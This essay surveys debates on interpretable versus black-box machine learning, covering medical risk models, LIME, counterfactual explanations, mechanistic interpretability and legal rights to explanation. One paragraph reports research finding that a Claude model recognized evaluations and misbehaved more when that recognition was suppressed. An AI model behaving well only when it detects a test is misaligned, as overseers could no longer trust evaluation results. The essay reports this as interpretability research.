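Mistakes are also more likely on long questionnaires. If clerks enter each of 130 answers wrongly 1% of the time, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99^130). With three answers, the figure is about 3%. In 2021 slides with the same title as her article, Rudin describes the case of Glenn Rodriguez, who was denied parole because of a miscalculated COMPAS score. A prisoner could catch such a mistake in the three-line rule because he can check it himself.

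### The patients with asthma

The best-known argument for using models people can read comes from medicine. In the mid-1990s, researchers tested several methods for predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks did best, reaching an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a readable method that adds up weighted facts about each patient. The researchers still decided not to use the networks on patients.

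Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, explain why. A less accurate system, which learned readable rules, had found that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. But a hospital that relied on the model to decide whom to admit might have sent them home, where their risk of dying was much higher than average.

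A good test score would have hidden the problem. Researchers test a model on patients it has not seen, but these patients came from the same records, so those with asthma had usually received intensive care too. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of patients with asthma die if they get intensive care and 20% die if they don't. A model that puts their risk at 5% does well on the test, and correcting it to 20% would make its score worse. The harm begins only when the hospital uses the model to decide who gets intensive care. Caruana (2022) adds in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* that such a model is good for a health insurer but needs repair before doctors use it to choose treatment.

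The researchers knew ways to remove the asthma pattern from the networks, such as retraining them without asthma patients. But they rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what similar patterns the networks had learned. They chose logistic regression, which had also learned that asthma lowers risk, because they could correct this by changing the weight on asthma.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a more flexible readable model on one of the old datasets, with 14,199 patients. It has the form

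risk score = baseline + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

where each fᵢ is a curve for one fact, such as age, and each fᵢⱼ covers a pair of facts. Doctors can look at every part as a graph. The model had an AUC of 0.857, the best of the five methods compared, with logistic regression at 0.843. The comparison left out neural networks, but the 1990s network had beaten logistic regression on this dataset by about 0.02, so the readable model roughly equalled it.

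The graphs showed the asthma pattern again. They also showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain seemed to lower the risk, perhaps for the same reason. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana says he believes the old network had learned the chest pain pattern too. Nobody noticed at the time because the rule-based system had not learned it.

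Reading the model did not reveal the correct risk for asthma patients, however. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) describes a repair that deletes the asthma effect, so that these patients get an average score. The paper calls this conservative, since their true risk may well be above average. The correct figure is hard to get from the records because so many of these patients had intensive care. Recognizing that the graph was wrong also took medical knowledge, and in a less familiar field a harmful pattern might look sensible.

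### Why a readable model often exists

Rudin holds that when the inputs are meaningful facts in a table, simple and complex methods usually perform about equally well. Many people assume that readable models must be less accurate. The US defence research agency DARPA illustrated this trade-off with a chart in 2016, but Rudin points out that the chart shows no actual data. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. Her team gained more from reading the results, which exposed errors in the data. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a contest in which entrants had to build a black box and then explain it. According to Rudin, readable models did just as well on the same data.

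She explains this with the Rashomon set, named after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. It contains every model whose error is within some small amount ε of the best model's error:

error(model) ≤ error(best model) + ε

Limited data cannot show which model is best. If a model is right two-thirds of the time and researchers test it on 1,000 cases, chance typically shifts its measured accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points. Many different models therefore look equally good. Rudin argues that if these models are numerous and varied, they probably include one that a simple model can closely imitate. A readable model of nearly the same accuracy would then exist, although finding it may take a lot of computing and expertise.

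This argument is about what is likely, and it guarantees nothing for a particular problem. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) cites later work, from 2022, that supports the first step by finding that Rashomon sets are large in practice. The second step needs care. On the pneumonia data, logistic regression scored 0.77 and the networks 0.86, so the trade-off between readability and accuracy was real for the readable methods available at the time.

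A large Rashomon set also makes decisions harder to justify. Two credit models may be equally accurate and readable but reject different applicants. An applicant can see why the bank's model turned her down, but not why the bank chose it over one that would have accepted her. Rudin sees having this choice as an advantage, because experts can pick the model that makes the most sense to them.

Her policy proposal is more modest than her paper's title suggests. She suggests that the law could forbid black boxes for certain serious decisions if a readable model performs equally well. A weaker version would only require sellers to report how accurate the readable methods were. Either rule would test the supposed trade-off between readability and accuracy case by case.

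### Images and language

Readable models become harder to read as they grow. Caruana and colleagues also built a readable model to predict which patients would soon return to hospital. It had 4,456 terms, so they showed only the six that mattered most for each of three patients. Each term is clear, but few doctors could check them all. This fits Søgaard's finding that models become unreadable because of their size.

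Images pose a different problem, because a single pixel means nothing on its own. Rudin proposes a network that compares parts of a picture with parts of its training pictures. It labels a bird a clay-colored sparrow because the head and throat resemble those of known sparrows. She reports that such networks are about as accurate as the networks they were adapted from. People can see which parts the network matched, but they cannot follow how it computes the resemblance. Another design, the concept bottleneck, first scores an image on named concepts and then predicts from those scores alone. According to *Chat-CBM* (2025), concept bottleneck models are often less accurate than black boxes.

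No language model in use is both readable and as capable as the leading general-purpose systems. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) surveys attempts to build readable language models and finds that researchers have tested most of them only at small or moderate scale and have no agreed way to measure readability. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) adds that these models typically do worse than black boxes on large, complex tasks.

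One approach forces most of a network's weights to zero during training. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that the parts of the network responsible for simple tasks were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models with a similar training loss. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that people can make sense of many of the remaining weights one by one. However, Gao and colleagues note that these models are less capable, run inefficiently on current hardware and are hard to scale up.

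The most ambitious attempt is Steerling-8B, a language model with about eight billion weights that Madsen and colleagues built at Guide Labs. Just before the model picks a word, a special layer splits its inner state into concepts. The score of each possible word is then an exact sum:

score = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

A user can see how much each concept added and can turn it up or down. On seven standard tests, the basic version averaged 51.6%, while six open models of similar size averaged between 48.2% and 67.3%. The version trained to follow instructions fell further behind, scoring 33.6% on six tests, while five other models averaged about 45%. The other models used roughly 2 to 16 times as much computing power, so readability does not explain the whole gap. When Madsen and colleagues trained smaller models with and without the concept layer, they found that the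 layer slightly reduced performance and that the reduction did not grow with model size.

Steerling is only partly readable, however. The concept layer accounts for about 89% of the size of the scores, but this figure includes concepts that nobody has named. The layer also relies on an ordinary large network to detect which concepts are present. A user can learn that "contract law" raised a word's score, but not how the network detected contract law in the text.

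### Whether insisting on readable models costs lives

If a readable model is as accurate as the black box, nobody loses by choosing it. The dispute is about cases where the readable model is less accurate. London had these cases in mind when he called a blanket preference for simpler models in medicine a "lethal prejudice".

In *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) reply that a readable model can help more patients than a more accurate black box. Patients benefit from a diagnosis only if doctors use it well, and experts often reject an algorithm's advice, especially when they find it opaque or have seen it make a mistake. Suppose the doctor from the previous section, who is right about 80 patients in 100, follows the black box, which is right about 90, in half of her cases, chosen at random. She will be right about 85. If she instead uses a readable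 model that is right about 87, and follows it nine times out of ten, she will be right about 86.

The numbers are invented, and the result depends on them. If she followed both models equally often, the black box would do better. Hatherley and colleagues also argue that even if doctors' preference for readable models is a prejudice, it gives designers a reason to build them. This argument is weaker, because training might change doctors' minds. Hatherley and colleagues do not want to ban black boxes, and they mention a study in which members of the public were less inclined to put readability before accuracy in healthcare than in other fields.

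London has a good reply, because he already wanted trials that measure patient outcomes. Such a trial would count cases where doctors ignored the black box, and it could compare both models in the same hospitals. It might also reveal the asthma mistake, if the models influenced who got intensive care and the researchers looked at patients with asthma separately.

Doboszewski and Elder (2026) argue in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* that astronomers can rely on opaque methods without making them readable, as long as they can check the results independently with other methods. A parole board that refuses release, like a bank that turns down a loan, has no such check on the individual decision.

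## The view that black boxes can be explained

Many researchers would keep an accurate black box and explain it. They accept that nobody can follow a large network step by step, but they think people can still learn when its outputs would be different or wrong. People can learn some of this by changing the input and watching the output, and some by finding the parts of the network that produce the output.

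### Probing a model from outside

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced the best-known method of probing from outside, LIME, in *Why Should I Trust You?* It works on any model that accepts an input and returns an output. A simple formula can't reproduce a complicated model everywhere, but it may come close for inputs that resemble one particular case, much as a short stretch of a curve looks straight. LIME looks for such a formula in four steps:

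1. Make many altered versions of the input, for example by deleting words from a text or greying out patches of a picture.
2. Run each version through the black box and record the output.
3. Give each version a weight, which is larger the closer the version is to the original.
4. Fit a simple model, usually a weighted sum of a few facts, to the recorded outputs.

An invented loan applicant has a risk score of 0.80, high debts and a short time in her job. LIME creates altered versions of her by replacing her debts, her time in the job, or both with the values of a typical applicant. In this example, each replacement halves the altered version's weight.

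| Debt | Time in job | Black box's score | Weight | Simple model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hers | hers | 0.80 | 1 | 0.78 |
| typical | hers | 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.39 |
| hers | typical | 0.47 | 0.5 | 0.51 |
| typical | typical | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.12 |

The simple model in the last column starts at 0.12, adds 0.39 for her debt and adds 0.27 for her short time in the job. These two numbers are the explanation, and they indicate that her debt counted for more. Of all weighted sums of the two facts, this one makes the following total as small as possible:

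Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

Here z is a version of the input, π(z) its weight, f(z) the black box's score and g(z) the simple model's score. The simple model is off by 0.02 for the applicant and by 0.08 for the version least like her. The larger error matters less because LIME is meant to describe the black box only for inputs similar to hers. Real uses involve more facts and thousands of versions, and the user limits how many facts the explanation may mention.

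The result depends on what counts as near. If all four versions had equal weight, her debt would add 0.36. If the more distant versions counted for almost nothing, it would add nearly 0.45. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) shows that fitting a LIME explanation adds uncertainty. Ribeiro and colleagues point out cases that LIME can't handle. If a model labels photographs "retro" because they are sepia-toned, a list of important patches won't reveal the reason. If the model's behaviour is very uneven even close to the original input, no weighted sum will fit. LIME can at least measure how well its simple model fits and report this to the user.

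Ribeiro and colleagues give an example of what such an explanation can add to a test score. They trained a classifier to tell posts in an atheism discussion group from posts in a Christian one, and it was right about 94% of the posts held back for testing. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were from the atheism group. On websites about the two subjects, with equal numbers of each, the classifier's accuracy was 57.3%, little better than chance. A second version, trained on data without many of these misleading words, scored lower on the original posts (88.6%) but higher on the websites (69.0%), so anyone choosing by test score would have picked the worse classifier.

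### The smallest change that would have mattered

A rejected loan applicant may care less about which facts weighed most than about what would have got her the loan. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, propose telling her that. In their example, a bank turned someone down because his income was £30,000, and would have offered him the loan if it had been £45,000. They call this a counterfactual explanation. It gives different values for some facts about the person, and the result the model would have returned if everything else had stayed the same.

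The applicant can use this explanation without knowing anything about the model. She can see part of the reason for the refusal and what to change before applying again. If she already earns £45,000, she also learns that the bank has the wrong figure and that she has grounds to contest the decision.

Finding a counterfactual is like training in reverse. Training holds the examples fixed and adjusts the model's weights. The search for a counterfactual holds the weights fixed and adjusts the example, looking for the altered facts x′ that minimize

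λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where x stands for the applicant's real facts, f(x′) for the score after the change, y′ for the score she needs and d for the distance between the real and altered facts. The computer raises λ until the altered score is close enough to y′. For the distance, Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the change in each fact by how much that fact typically varies between people, and adding up the results. This tends to produce explanations that change only one or two facts.

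The choice of distance determines what advice the applicant gets. Suppose incomes typically lie £10,000 from the median and debts £1,000. Then £15,000 more income is a distance of 1.5 and £2,000 less debt is a distance of 2, so she would be advised to raise her income, although she might find it much easier to pay off £2,000. This example illustrates Rudin's objection. Wachter and colleagues would answer by offering several counterfactuals and taking account of what the person can change.

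Wachter and colleagues tried the method on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam score and race. With a crude measure of distance, the search proposed impossible grade averages such as −1.6 and 8.4, but with the better measure it produced sensible statements. For example, one Black student with an exam score of 28 would have had an average predicted grade if the student had scored 33.5 and been white. This showed that the network's predictions depended on race. The counterfactuals for white students left race unchanged, but they stress that this didn't mean race had played no part in those students' predictions.

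A counterfactual also describes the model and may be poor practical advice, because the method treats each fact as if it could change alone. For example, an applicant who moves to a better-paid job also resets her time in the job to zero, and the model may then refuse her again.

### The classifier that recognized horses by a tag

The best-known success of explanation methods came from a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. *Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) compared a deep neural network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older kind of program that summarizes the small-scale patterns in a picture. Both had learned to recognize what such photographs show, and they recognized horses about equally well, scoring 81.60% and 80.45% respectively on a standard measure of precision.

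Bach and colleagues made heatmaps, which show how much each part of a picture contributed to the output. Their method starts with the final score and divides it backwards through the program's layers. If a unit's share of the score is 0.9, and it received 2 from one input and 1 from another, the first input gets 0.6 and the second 0.3. This continues until every pixel has a share. Unlike LIME, this method uses the program's own weights, so it needs access to them.

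The deep network's heatmap highlighted the horse. The Fisher vector classifier's heatmap highlighted almost only the bottom left corner, where a close look revealed a copyright tag. When Bach and colleagues removed the tag, the classifier became much less able to recognize the horse, while the deep network's output hardly changed. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019), by much of the same team, reports that about a fifth of the horse pictures carried such a tag. When the team pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the classifier changed its answer from "car" to "horse".

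The heatmap showed the researchers where to look, drawing attention to a tag nobody had noticed. Defenders of a proven record could correctly reply that a better test, with photographs from another source, would have exposed the fault without a heatmap, and the cutting and pasting is what proved the tag mattered. But somebody has to suspect a tag before they can test for it. The heatmap was also useful because the researchers could see at once that a copyright tag has nothing to do with horses. In a medical scan, a doctor might not know whether the highlighted patch should matter.

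The deep network also had a fault. It accepted only square pictures, so the researchers padded the edges of the others, and it learned to recognize aeroplanes partly by the plain blue padding. Experts had looked through heatmaps for all 20 kinds of object without noticing this. Lapuschkin and colleagues found the fault only when a program grouped heatmaps that showed similar strategies. An institution that relies on explanations therefore needs a way to examine them in bulk, because a person who reads them one at a time can miss a pattern.

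### Looking inside a network

A heatmap shows which parts of an input mattered but not what the network did with them. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find that out. Checking which inputs activate a single unit often fails to explain what the unit does, because networks seem to pack many unrelated concepts into one unit, as researchers report in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series of articles from the AI company Anthropic. This is probably because a network has to represent more concepts than it has units. It can do so by giving each concept a pattern of activity across many units, which researchers call a feature.

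To find features, they train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the activity of one layer as a sum of patterns from a long list:

activity ≈ s₁ × pattern₁ + s₂ × pattern₂ + …

Training penalizes both inaccurate copies and the use of many patterns at once, so nearly all the strengths s are zero for any given input. Researchers then read the texts that activate a pattern most strongly and name the pattern, for example "Golden Gate Bridge".

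A circuit is a group of connected parts that do a job together. One of the first that researchers found in language models, the induction head, helps a model continue text that repeats itself. Suppose a story has mentioned "Mrs Abernathy" and the model has just read "Mrs" again. One part of the circuit has marked each word with the word before it. A later part searches for a word marked "Mrs", finds "Abernathy" and makes the model more likely to write it next.

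A name for a feature is a guess until researchers test it by intervening. They delete the feature, strengthen it or replace it with another, and check whether the output changes as they predicted. In 2024 Anthropic strengthened the Golden Gate Bridge feature in one of its Claude models, and the model began to describe itself as the bridge. In 2025 Anthropic researchers studied how a model names the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Features for Texas were active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced these with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is stronger evidence than a heatmap gives, because it identifies an intermediate step and shows that the answer depends on it.

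The same approach can help people interpret good test results. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, cites Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model often recognized that researchers were testing it, so it might have behaved worse in real use. When Anthropic's researchers weakened the internal patterns linked to this recognition, the model misbehaved more often in some tests. They could not have learned from the test results alone how much the good behaviour depended on the model recognizing a test.

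These methods still explain only parts of what a large model does. When OpenAI replaced some of the activity inside GPT-4 with a sparse autoencoder's copy in 2024, the model performed about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power, so the copy had left out a good deal. Anthropic's researchers said in 2025 that their method of tracing circuits gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) write in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that the field still needs better ways to divide networks into parts and to check descriptions of those parts.

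In the May 2026 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Goel and colleagues report that a feature's connections to later parts of the network predict whether strengthening it will change what the model does. A feature that reliably appears along with a concept may therefore be the wrong one to adjust. In the June issue, Der and colleagues describe sparse autoencoders as a valuable tool and present a new version. Nanda's team, meanwhile, has become more pragmatic, working on safety problems in current models and judging its methods by whether they help with tasks that researchers can test.

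Developers can already answer specific questions about a network by studying its inside. A hospital that buys a system usually has neither the weights nor the specialists to do this, and a patient is even less able to. Both depend on the developer to ask the right questions and publish the answers.

### Whether an explanation has to be exact

All these methods simplify, and Rudin objects that an explanation that differs from the black box must sometimes be wrong. Páez (2019), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, grants this but denies that it makes explanations useless. His example is a subway map, which distorts the distances between stations and the course of the tunnels so that passengers can understand the network, but must get the lines, stations and interchanges right. Scientists also use inexact models. Newton's physics is strictly false, but it would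 be odd to deny that an engineer can use it to understand why a bridge collapsed.

The subway map works because passengers know what not to use it for, such as measuring walking distances. An explanation that is wrong in unknown cases, as in Rudin's objection, is more like a map with some stations in the wrong place. Páez recognizes this danger and requires that an explanatory model be as faithful as possible and that users be told all its limits, including where it breaks down. His argument therefore supports explanations that are wrong only in known cases, but gives little support to those that merely sound convincing.

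Páez defends inexact explanations, but he is strict about the kind of understanding they should provide. He distinguishes understanding how a system's parts depend on each other from functional understanding, which covers only how outputs vary with inputs. Changing some inputs and watching the score, as LIME does, gives functional understanding, which he thinks is a weak basis for predicting other cases. In his view, settling for it means trusting the black box like an oracle. People could not tell from it whether patterns in past data will hold in future, or why a system made a harmful mistake, which a court may need to know. He prefers a simpler model that represents how the black box works, such as a decision tree that imitates it over a stated range of cases.

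*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) argues that post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after the output, are still worth having. Hatherley had earlier argued for readable models in medicine. The paper quotes Páez in support, yet it defends the functional understanding that he finds inadequate. On its account, a doctor who can predict how a change in the patient's data would alter the output has some causal understanding of the system, even if she knows nothing about its layers. This helps her judge how much weight to give its advice and explain her decision to the patient. The paper also cites a study in which radiologists found lung lesions more accurately when heatmaps accompanied the system's output.

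Critics object that explaining an output does not show that it is right. Hatherley and colleagues agree, but they think an explanation can be part of a doctor's justification for what she does. The rest can come from the system's track record, its known weaknesses, the data behind it and what its makers did to avoid bias. Like Søgaard and Peters, they add that doctors' explanations of their own judgements may not match how they reached them.

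How accurate an explanation must be depends on how a person uses it. Suppose a heatmap draws a radiologist's attention to a shadow on a scan. She examines it, decides that it looks malignant and orders a biopsy. What she saw in the shadow justifies the biopsy, even if the heatmap is wrong and the network was responding to a mark left by the scanner. But if she concludes from the heatmap that the network will also work at a hospital with different scanners, the error could harm patients, because the network may fail there.

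The radiologist is also better placed than most users, because she can look at the scan herself. A loan officer who learns that "short time in job" raised a score can check that the fact is correct, but he can't tell by looking at the applicant whether she will repay. He has to rely more on the explanation, so its accuracy matters more. Hatherley and colleagues describe the black box problem as a collection of problems and don't claim to solve it completely. They also want training for doctors and continued monitoring of the systems in use.

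### When the missing knowledge is about the world

The philosopher Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that people often blame opacity when the problem is a different lack of knowledge. To use a model to understand something in the world, such as a disease, scientists need evidence that what the model has picked up is what matters in reality. Sullivan calls a lack of such evidence link uncertainty.

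A completely readable model may still not explain a real phenomenon without evidence connecting the two. The economist Thomas Schelling put two kinds of coin on a checkerboard and moved any coin if fewer than 30% of its neighbours were of its own kind. The board ended up segregated. Anyone can follow the rule, and the result shows how mild preferences could divide a city. But researchers needed evidence about how people choose where to live before they could conclude that such preferences had divided any real city.

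Sullivan then compares three neural networks that she considers equally opaque:

- **Skin cancer.** This network classifies photographs of moles. Doctors already have extensive evidence that a mole's appearance is a sign of melanoma, so she thinks the network can help them understand why a particular mole needs a biopsy.
- **Future illness.** Deep Patient learned from the records of about 700,000 patients and predicts 78 conditions, including schizophrenia. Its builders found that it did badly on uncomplicated diabetes, perhaps because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups. This suggests that it partly tracks doctors' decisions to order tests, so it says less about why people fall ill.
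- **Sexual orientation.** This network guessed orientation from dating-site photographs, with an AUC of 0.91 for men and 0.83 for women when it had five pictures of each person. Its builders took the result as support for a theory about hormones before birth. But the network also picked up grooming and the conventions of profile pictures, which have nothing to do with such hormones.

The three networks are equally opaque, but scientists can learn much more from some than from others. Sullivan concludes that the difference comes from the evidence outside the model. A complete list of the third network's weights would not have made the hormone theory any more plausible. She advises scientists who want to understand more to follow up the patterns a model finds with trials and long-term studies, instead of concentrating on its inner details.

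Her argument still requires some explanation of the model, however. Medical knowledge about moles supports the first network only if it looks at the mole rather than, for example, a ruler that a doctor placed beside it. Sullivan says that a model's users need a rough idea of what it responds to, and that heatmaps and similar methods can supply that idea. These methods help to identify the pattern a model uses, and outside research shows whether that pattern is related to what the model predicts.

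In *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, Jensen (2025) replies that Sullivan still expects too much from such models. Jensen thinks that they are already grounded in evidence, because they pick up dependencies in real data, but that scientists don't know the mechanism behind those dependencies. On this view, Deep Patient may have found a real connection between a test result and a later illness, but it cannot explain the illness until someone discovers how the two are connected. The dispute matters less to a bank, which wants to predict repayment and can do so without a theory of why people default.

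Sullivan later qualified her position in a way that matters more to banks and hospitals. In *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models*, she argues that the requirements for a model depend on inductive risk, the risk of harm from accepting a false conclusion. The greater this risk, the better the outside evidence and the more transparent the model must be. A rough heatmap may be enough for an astronomer sorting galaxies, but a doctor who uses a network to decide on surgery should demand a more exact account of what it responds to.

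## The view that people are owed reasons for decisions about them

An applicant who learns that her short time in her job raised her risk score knows part of what caused the bank to refuse her. She can still ask why a short time in a job should count against her. Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, observes that people who ask "why?" after a refusal want a justification, not just a causal explanation. The system's good track record doesn't provide one either, because it supports the forecast without showing that it is fair to refuse the applicant.

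Some philosophers and lawyers hold that anyone with power over a person owes that person reasons they can examine and dispute. Müller wants the people who use an AI system to be able to explain the decisions they base on it; he does not expect the system itself to produce the reasons. Sometimes these people could explain a decision but choose not to, as when a bank tells a customer only that the system has decided, although the bank could find out how.

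### Reasons that move and reasons that justify

Philosophers distinguish two kinds of reason for an action. A motivating reason is what moved somebody to act. A normative reason is something that counts in favour of the action, whether or not anybody acted on it. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) gives the example of John, who fears he has caught a blood-borne disease. He donates blood because he knows that the transfusion service will test it and tell him the result. His wish to be tested explains the donation but doesn't justify it, because his doctor could have tested him without putting other patients at risk.

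Babic and colleagues argue that people affected by black boxes are owed normative reasons, meaning reasons that morally justify the decision. They imagine a patient, Tom, whom an algorithm has placed low in the queue for a kidney. A method such as LIME would show Tom which facts weighed most in a simplified model of the algorithm. In their view, this would neither explain what actually moved him down the queue nor give a moral argument for leaving him there.

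Babic and colleagues think the hospital should make that argument itself. It could cite how badly each patient needs a kidney, how likely the transplant is to succeed and how many healthy years it would add. It might also insist that race and religion must never count. They doubt that a machine could make this argument, because neither facts nor majority opinion can settle which values should prevail. They conclude that people can trust a model that is reliable and justifiable even if nobody can explain it.

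They compare this with how American appeal courts work. An appeal judge takes the facts as the trial court found them, reads the reasons in its opinion and asks whether they are sound in law. She does not usually try to find out what the trial judge was thinking.

Sometimes the results alone show that a decision will be hard to justify. Suppose the queue contains 50 Black patients in their twenties, all in good health, and 50 white patients in their fifties, all in poor health. The algorithm puts every white patient ahead of every Black patient, and Tom, who is Black, comes 57th. People can see that this ranking is hard to defend without looking inside the algorithm. Babic and colleagues add that a fair process, such as a random draw, might justify even a lopsided result.

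### Why a justification needs some explanation

In the example of the random draw, a fair draw would put all the white patients first about once in 10^29 attempts. Anyone who defended the queue as the result of a draw would therefore have to prove that the draw had taken place, which is a claim about what caused the ranking.

The comparison with appeal courts has a similar weakness. A trial judge writes an opinion before the appeal, but a kidney algorithm does not, so the hospital has to write the reasons afterwards. Those reasons may not be what determined Tom's place in the queue. Suppose a clerk typed his age as 82 instead of 28. The hospital could give a good argument for ranking older patients lower, and Tom would still be in the wrong place. To find the mistake, somebody has to know that his recorded age moved him down.

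Babic and colleagues concede in a footnote that an appeal judge would care if the trial judge had taken a bribe, and a bribe is a motivating reason. Their rule that race must never enter the calculation also concerns motivating reasons, so a list of good reasons for the ranking cannot show whether the algorithm followed it.

In another of their examples, a simple and otherwise fair algorithm for the organ queue marks patients down for driving a red sports car. They use it to show, rightly, that people can understand an algorithm and still not trust it. But people could object to the red-car rule only because they could see it. An explanation can't replace a justification, but it shows people what needs to be justified. The hospital can defend its aims and the overall pattern of its decisions without knowing much about how the algorithm works, but it needs to know more to defend Tom's place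 in the queue.

Babic and colleagues think that only some automated decisions call for a justification, such as those about scarce medical care but not each trade that a program makes on a stock exchange. For cases in between, they suggest that people could apply for a justification, much as they can appeal against a judgment. They value giving justifications partly because it restrains power, since officials who have to state their reasons give others something to challenge. It also shows respect for a person who has to go without. They warn that institutions may use justifications merely to placate people.

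### Power and public reason

The political version of this view starts from citizens' disagreement about religion and morality. The philosopher John Rawls held that citizens should justify important laws to one another with reasons all of them could reasonably accept. He called this public reason. Reuben Binns applied the idea to algorithms in *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* (2018). People who build a decision system have to choose what it should aim for and which mistakes are worse, and the people subject to its decisions may not share their standards. Binns argues that the decision-maker must be able to defend these choices on grounds that reasonable people could accept, whatever their other convictions. Kate Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* (2022) appeals more directly to the individual's interests, arguing that people need to understand how institutions decide about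 them so that they can plan ahead and stand up for themselves afterwards.

Suppose the bank's model gives lower scores to applicants whose neighbours have failed to repay loans, and these applicants really are more likely to default. Binns holds that the bank must still tell a careful borrower why her neighbours' defaults should count against her. The bank might argue that using this information makes loans cheaper for most people. She might answer that lenders should judge people by their own conduct. Fellow citizens could weigh both arguments, but they couldn't judge whether the practice was justified if the bank said only that its model had found a pattern.

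In *Public Constitutional AI*, Abiri (2024) thinks opacity undermines legitimacy, the widespread belief that those in power exercise it rightfully. A person often cannot learn what drove the decision about her, and the public cannot see the general rules and assumptions behind the system. His remedy builds on Anthropic's method of training language models to follow written principles. He wants citizens to write the principles, for private companies' models as well as the government's, which would open the general rules to debate. But he recognizes that published principles often leave the reasoning behind a particular decision hidden, so they would do little for Tom.

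The demand for public reasons is easier to defend when it applies to a parole board than when it applies to a phone company. Customers can usually go to another phone company, and private firms don't normally have to justify their choices to the public. The demand on phone companies becomes more plausible if they all buy their credit scores from the same firm, because a customer with a bad score then has nowhere else to go.

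### A secret score in a prison sentence

Courts have had to decide how much of this the law requires. In Wisconsin, prosecutors charged Eric Loomis in connection with a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing from a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, the risk program that Rudin criticizes, that put him at high risk of reoffending. The judge referred to the scores when sentencing him to six years in prison.

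Loomis appealed, arguing among other things that the program's secrecy violated his right to due process because he could not check how it had turned his answers into scores. The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against him in *State v. Loomis* (2016), noting that he could check the information that went into the program, since it came from public records and his own answers.

The court did let judges consider the scores only within limits. They may not use them to decide whether somebody goes to prison or for how long, and they must state other reasons that independently support the sentence. Sentencing reports with COMPAS scores must also include warnings that the company keeps its method secret, that the scores describe groups of offenders rather than individuals, and that some studies have raised concerns about how the program classifies minority offenders. At the time, the warnings also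 had to disclose that nobody had validated the program on Wisconsin's population.

This solution resembles the one Babic and colleagues propose. The sentence stands if the judge's stated reasons support it, even though nobody in court can explain the score. But if the score influenced the sentence, the stated reasons conceal that, and if it didn't, it is hard to see why the judge needed it. A judge who reads the warnings knows to be cautious but not whether a particular score is too high or too low, and Loomis never learned what had raised his score.

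### A refused phone contract

The Court of Justice of the EU took a different approach in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case with much less at stake. A mobile phone operator had refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman the court calls CK. It relied on an automated assessment by the credit-scoring firm Dun & Bradstreet, which rated her as not creditworthy.

The Austrian data protection authority ordered the firm to give CK meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. The firm challenged the order in court, claiming trade secrecy, and lost in 2019. But the city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the firm had already told her enough. She had received a score and a statement that certain social and demographic facts about her had "equal weighting". Strangely, this information suggested that her credit was very good.

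An invented example shows how little CK could learn from the statement about weighting. Suppose the firm gives each person marks out of 100 for age, address and time at that address, and approves anyone whose average is at least 50. CK gets 70 for her age, 11 for her address and 60 for her time there, so her average is 47. The firm can truthfully tell her that the three facts have equal weight, but she cannot work out from this that it refused her the contract because of her address.

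CK went to another court in Vienna, which asked an expert what the firm should disclose. The expert said the firm should give CK the personal data it had used, the mathematical formula, the value it had given her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the firm to provide a list of scores produced by the same method in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information. The Vienna court then asked the Court of Justice what EU law required.

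The answer depended on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. Article 15(1)(h) entitles people subject to automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The judges held that this gives people a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. They reasoned that the purpose of this right is to help people use Article 22(3), which allows them to express their point of view and contest an automated decision. Nobody can do this properly without understanding the reasons for the decision.

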